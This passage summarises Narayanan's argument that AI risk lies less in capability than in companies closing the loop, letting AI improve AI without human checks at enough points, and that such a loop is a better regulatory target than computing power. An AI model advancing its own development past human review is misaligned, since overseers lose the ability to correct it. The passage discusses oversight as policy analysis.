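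Narayanan doubts that anyone can measure true progress while it is happening, and would watch for a change in how companies work. Narayanan argues that growing capability need not make AI less safe as long as people check AI research at enough points, and that the danger comes when companies close the loop by letting AI improve AI without those checks. Narayanan considers this a better target for regulation than computing power or a definition of superintelligence. An inspector could look for a closed loop without waiting for enough new models to reveal a change in the trend. But a company might remove its checks gradually, leaving no clear date when the loop closed.
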